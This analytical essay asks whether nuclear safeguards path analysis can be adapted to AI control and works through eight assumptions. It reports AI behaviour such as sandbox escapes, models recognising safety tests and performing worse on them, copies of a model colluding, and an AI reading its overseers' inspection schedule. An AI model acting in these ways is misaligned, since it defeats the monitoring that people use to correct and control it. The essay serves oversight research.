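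Permitted work can also hide forbidden work. Warhead production would be alarming in a country without nuclear weapons but is routine in a nuclear-armed state. Inspectors would therefore need to know the normal level of activity in detail, which could require much more intrusive monitoring than past treaties allowed. A violation might also take very little time, so detection would have to be equally fast.

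The usual measures of a path's attractiveness also became less informative. A nuclear-armed state already has the necessary skills and may already have paid for the equipment, so difficulty and cost do little to distinguish one path from another.

This was one workshop on an invented treaty, and it did not test whether the adapted method would detect cheating. It does show that adapting the method takes a lot of work, even when the new field still involves nuclear weapons, inspectors and states. An important similarity between an AI coding agent and the nuclear-armed state is that many of their permitted actions could also serve a forbidden purpose.

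### Eight assumptions

| Assumption of the nuclear method | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Every path ends in a known material | Fails |
| Inspectors can measure and balance the material | Fails for models, holds in part for chips |
| Physics limits the processes | Holds in part |
| Steps take a known amount of time | Fails at present |
| The inspected party's abilities change slowly | Fails |
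| The analysis can ignore intention | Holds in part |
| Some people are trusted | Holds in part |
| The adversary does not see the list | Holds in part |

### No agreed end point

An acquisition path ends when a state has enough weapons-usable material, an amount the IAEA can specify in kilograms. For AI, overseers most want to prevent loss of control, but Stix and colleagues found no common definition of it. Some researchers think it requires an AI more intelligent than people, while others think a sufficiently capable machine is enough. The *International AI Safety Report* describes it as a situation with no clear way to regain control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible.

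The differences affect which incidents count. A bill introduced in the US Senate applies the term to a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would arguably include the sandbox escapes of 2026. A statement by experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 reserves the term for systems that pose catastrophic and existential risks, which would exclude those escapes. Stix and colleagues also looked for a usable definition in aviation, defence and other industries, but the term's meaning varies there too, often within a single industry.

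The assumption therefore fails for loss of control as a whole. Analysts can still start an analysis by choosing a narrower end point, as Anthropic did when it ended each of its pathways at an intermediate outcome. But if two companies choose different end points, their lists will be hard to compare. The IAEA avoids this problem by using the same end point for every country.

### Copies and balances

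The IAEA said in 2014 that nuclear material accountancy would remain at the core of safeguards. Accountants check a store by calculating the missing material:

M = B + R − S − E

B is the amount at the start of the period, R is what arrived, S is what left, and E is what inspectors find at the end. If a store starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should hold 105. If inspectors find 97, M is 8 kilograms, which is a significant quantity.

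The calculation works because taking plutonium reduces the amount left behind. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone who gains access to the weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material. The owner still has every file after such a theft, so M is zero.

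It is even harder to measure what a model can do than to locate its weights. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares the IAEA with five arrangements for governing AI. Rost argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no equivalent, because a test can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Evaluators may also need to match a model's abilities to judge them, a problem inspectors don't face when counting centrifuges.

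Even the abilities that evaluators find are hard to quantify. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. To set an upper limit, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. The problem persists with newer models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

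Chips are the most promising thing to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a registry of AI chips to material accountancy, and monitoring a data centre's power use to environmental sampling. But monitors cannot tell a chip's purpose from the chip itself. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, observes that a cluster of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power and cooling, which helps monitors, but that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

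Researchers also have not settled how many chips inspectors would have to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether monitoring should begin at data centres with the equivalent of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and concludes that current information is not enough for a conclusive answer. The assumption therefore holds partly for chips, because inspectors could learn how much computing power a country or company has but would know much less about what it uses that power for.

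### Where physics still sets limits

Only a limited number of processes can enrich uranium, and all of them need special equipment. This is why experts could describe the known processes in a few volumes of the IAEA's physical model.

Training the most advanced AI models also has physical requirements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) estimates that if past trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. The suppliers are easier to watch than those in the nuclear industry. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

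Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found significantly better algorithms or could spread training across many sites. There is good reason to expect some weakening. A significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kilograms, but Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that an AI capability usually becomes cheaper to copy after a developer first demonstrates it, because chips and algorithms keep improving and know-how spreads. More people can then afford it, and the burden of keeping it from them grows.

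The limits also apply mainly to building a model. Running one takes far less computing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that a model's use is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to track every running copy. Keeping the weights in a few data centres is a promising approach, but security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing them could take many years to develop.

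Physical limits help an inspectorate work out who can train an advanced model, but they are much less useful for listing how a model already running inside a company could evade oversight. Such a model acts through software, which has no short, stable list of processes that experts could write down in advance.

### How long a step takes

Nuclear inspectors need to check some materials only once a year because turning them into weapon components takes months. No similar table of times seems to exist for the steps an AI system might take to evade oversight. In the September 2026 incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which at least suggests the time scale on which developers have to work.

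Published figures on task length do not fill this gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. These lengths are based on how long the tasks take people, so a model may finish a 16-hour task in much less time.

Allen and colleagues faced a similar problem with warheads and concluded that detection must take no longer than the violation itself. The reasoning behind the IAEA's timetable therefore still applies to AI, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the AI completes the path. But analysts cannot yet assign defensible numbers to the steps, so the nuclear method loses one of its main ways to rank paths.

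### Abilities that change within months

Iraq worked on enrichment for most of a decade but had not completed a plant when the 1991 war began. The IAEA can base its plans on path times measured in years because a country's industry rarely changes much between assessments.

AI developers have less time. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on how quickly a leading developer's models are improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

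The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work. Anthropic's redactions also limit what outsiders can check.

Part of the acceleration is visible only from inside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed except for a single jump. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A threat analysis based on released models may therefore already be out of date when it is published.

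If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years, the longest time the IAEA allows for a near-term path. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, a measurement error equal to about 15 months of progress at the faster rate.

None of this measures the ability to evade oversight, which could grow faster or more slowly than the ability to do research. But the assumption of slow change fails even at the low end of METR's range, because Anthropic's pilot risk report left out two newer models on the day the company finished it.

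### Intention and the problem of tests

The IAEA leaves a government's intentions out of its list of paths, and AI control likewise leaves out a model's intentions. Stix and colleagues also set aside the model's capabilities. The IAEA's rule works partly because inspectors can reliably use the country's plants and industry in place of its intentions, whereas AI analysts have a weaker substitute.

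A model's intentions can also affect the tests used as a substitute for measuring nuclear material. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and warns that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. If a model performs worse in a test than it could, the result depends partly on what the model is trying to achieve. A government can hide plutonium from inspectors, but its intentions do not change the weight of the plutonium they measure.

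Nuclear safeguards analysis assumes that analysts can judge which paths are open to a state without knowing its intentions. For AI, this assumption holds when a safeguard works whatever the model's goals are, such as removing its access to a system. It fails when analysts drop a path from the list because the model did badly in a test, unless they have separate evidence that the model was performing at its full ability.

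### Trusted people and untrusted colleagues

The 1978 handbook exempted senior managers from suspicion. An AI developer also has to trust somebody, because people who all distrusted each other could not run a safeguards programme. But developers now use AI systems in jobs that used to require a trusted person.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. Existing policies and detection programmes have not yet adapted to this risk. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* adds that AI combines the difficult parts of insider and outsider threats. Like employees, AI systems need broad and detailed access to do their work, and like outside attackers, they may outnumber the defenders.

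In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer think some concepts from staff vetting could be useful for AI, despite profound differences between people and AI. They also concede that personnel security is an immature discipline and that many of its methods rest on limited evidence.

The handbook cut a path's weight to a quarter if the path needed two insiders, on the view that collusion makes theft harder. This shortcut looks especially doubtful for AI, because two copies of the same model might share a tendency to misbehave without either having to recruit the other. An analyst could still exempt named people from suspicion, with the same loss of coverage as in 1978, but has no comparable reason to exempt an AI system that monitors another.

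### Can the list stay secret?

Nuclear analysts protect their results. The handbook recommended secrecy for completed analyses, and the IAEA keeps its approach to each country in internal documents.

AI developers find it harder to keep such a list secret because they use AI to do the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model help produce and sort their scenarios, and Anthropic asked Claude to review its August risk report. A model that helps write or check a list sees what is on it. Later models may also learn from whatever a developer publishes, because they are trained on large amounts of public text. Developers could keep a list from the models it concerns, but they would lose some of those models' help.

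Rost's evidence that models recognise tests is only indirectly relevant to this. It suggests that a model can sometimes work out how people are checking it without having seen any list.

The nuclear method does not require complete secrecy. The IAEA publishes its significant quantities and the intervals it aims for. In the Jülich researchers' game, random inspections deter a state that knows how likely each check is, as long as it cannot find out which one is coming. An inspected country normally cannot see the inspectors' schedule, but an AI system working on its developer's own computers might be able to. The assumption therefore holds for AI only to the extent that the system's permissions prevent this.

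### The argument over nuclear analogies

Most published arguments about AI and nuclear weapons concern treaties and institutions, and only some of them bear on how to find threats.

Belfield defends the idea of an international agency for AI, modelled on the IAEA, against three criticisms. The first is that states agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield replies that important states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply more evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that the trained model may be intangible, but training requires expensive equipment and energy that inspectors could monitor. The third is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that it has been remarkably successful according to most assessments.

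The reply about software is persuasive for training but much less so for what happens afterwards. Supporters sometimes overstate the IAEA's record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the agency's system a "vital role model" and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, but an Iranian opposition group had disclosed the Natanz site first. The paper's other example is stronger, since inspectors did find discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

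Other supporters draw narrower lessons. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, found that in a dataset of arms control treaties, all ten clauses protecting a country's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment appear in treaties between two states. The centre expects that countries would also do some of the monitoring of AI computing themselves, but it sees a strong historical case for a neutral inspectorate if many states join. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) also finds the comparison useful but warns that governments will probably accept less costly verification for AI as long as they give AI security a low priority.

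*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises people who design AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking and planning. This advice conflicts less than it seems to with AI control, which plans for a model that is trying to defeat its safeguards. Demands based on the worst case can prevent agreement on a treaty, because a treaty needs the consent of the states it binds, but a company can restrict its model without the model's consent.

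Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether, starting from AI's potential to increase a state's power significantly. They object to limits on what states may build, so their argument hardly affects a developer that wants to find weaknesses in its own oversight. Rost's objection is more serious for path analysis. Rost writes that an "IAEA for AI" that cannot measure what it inspects would copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on. A company that copied the IAEA's tables and probabilities could make the same mistake.

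In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Diversion path analysis fits that priority because the Department of Energy developed it for American plants and could use it without another government's agreement.
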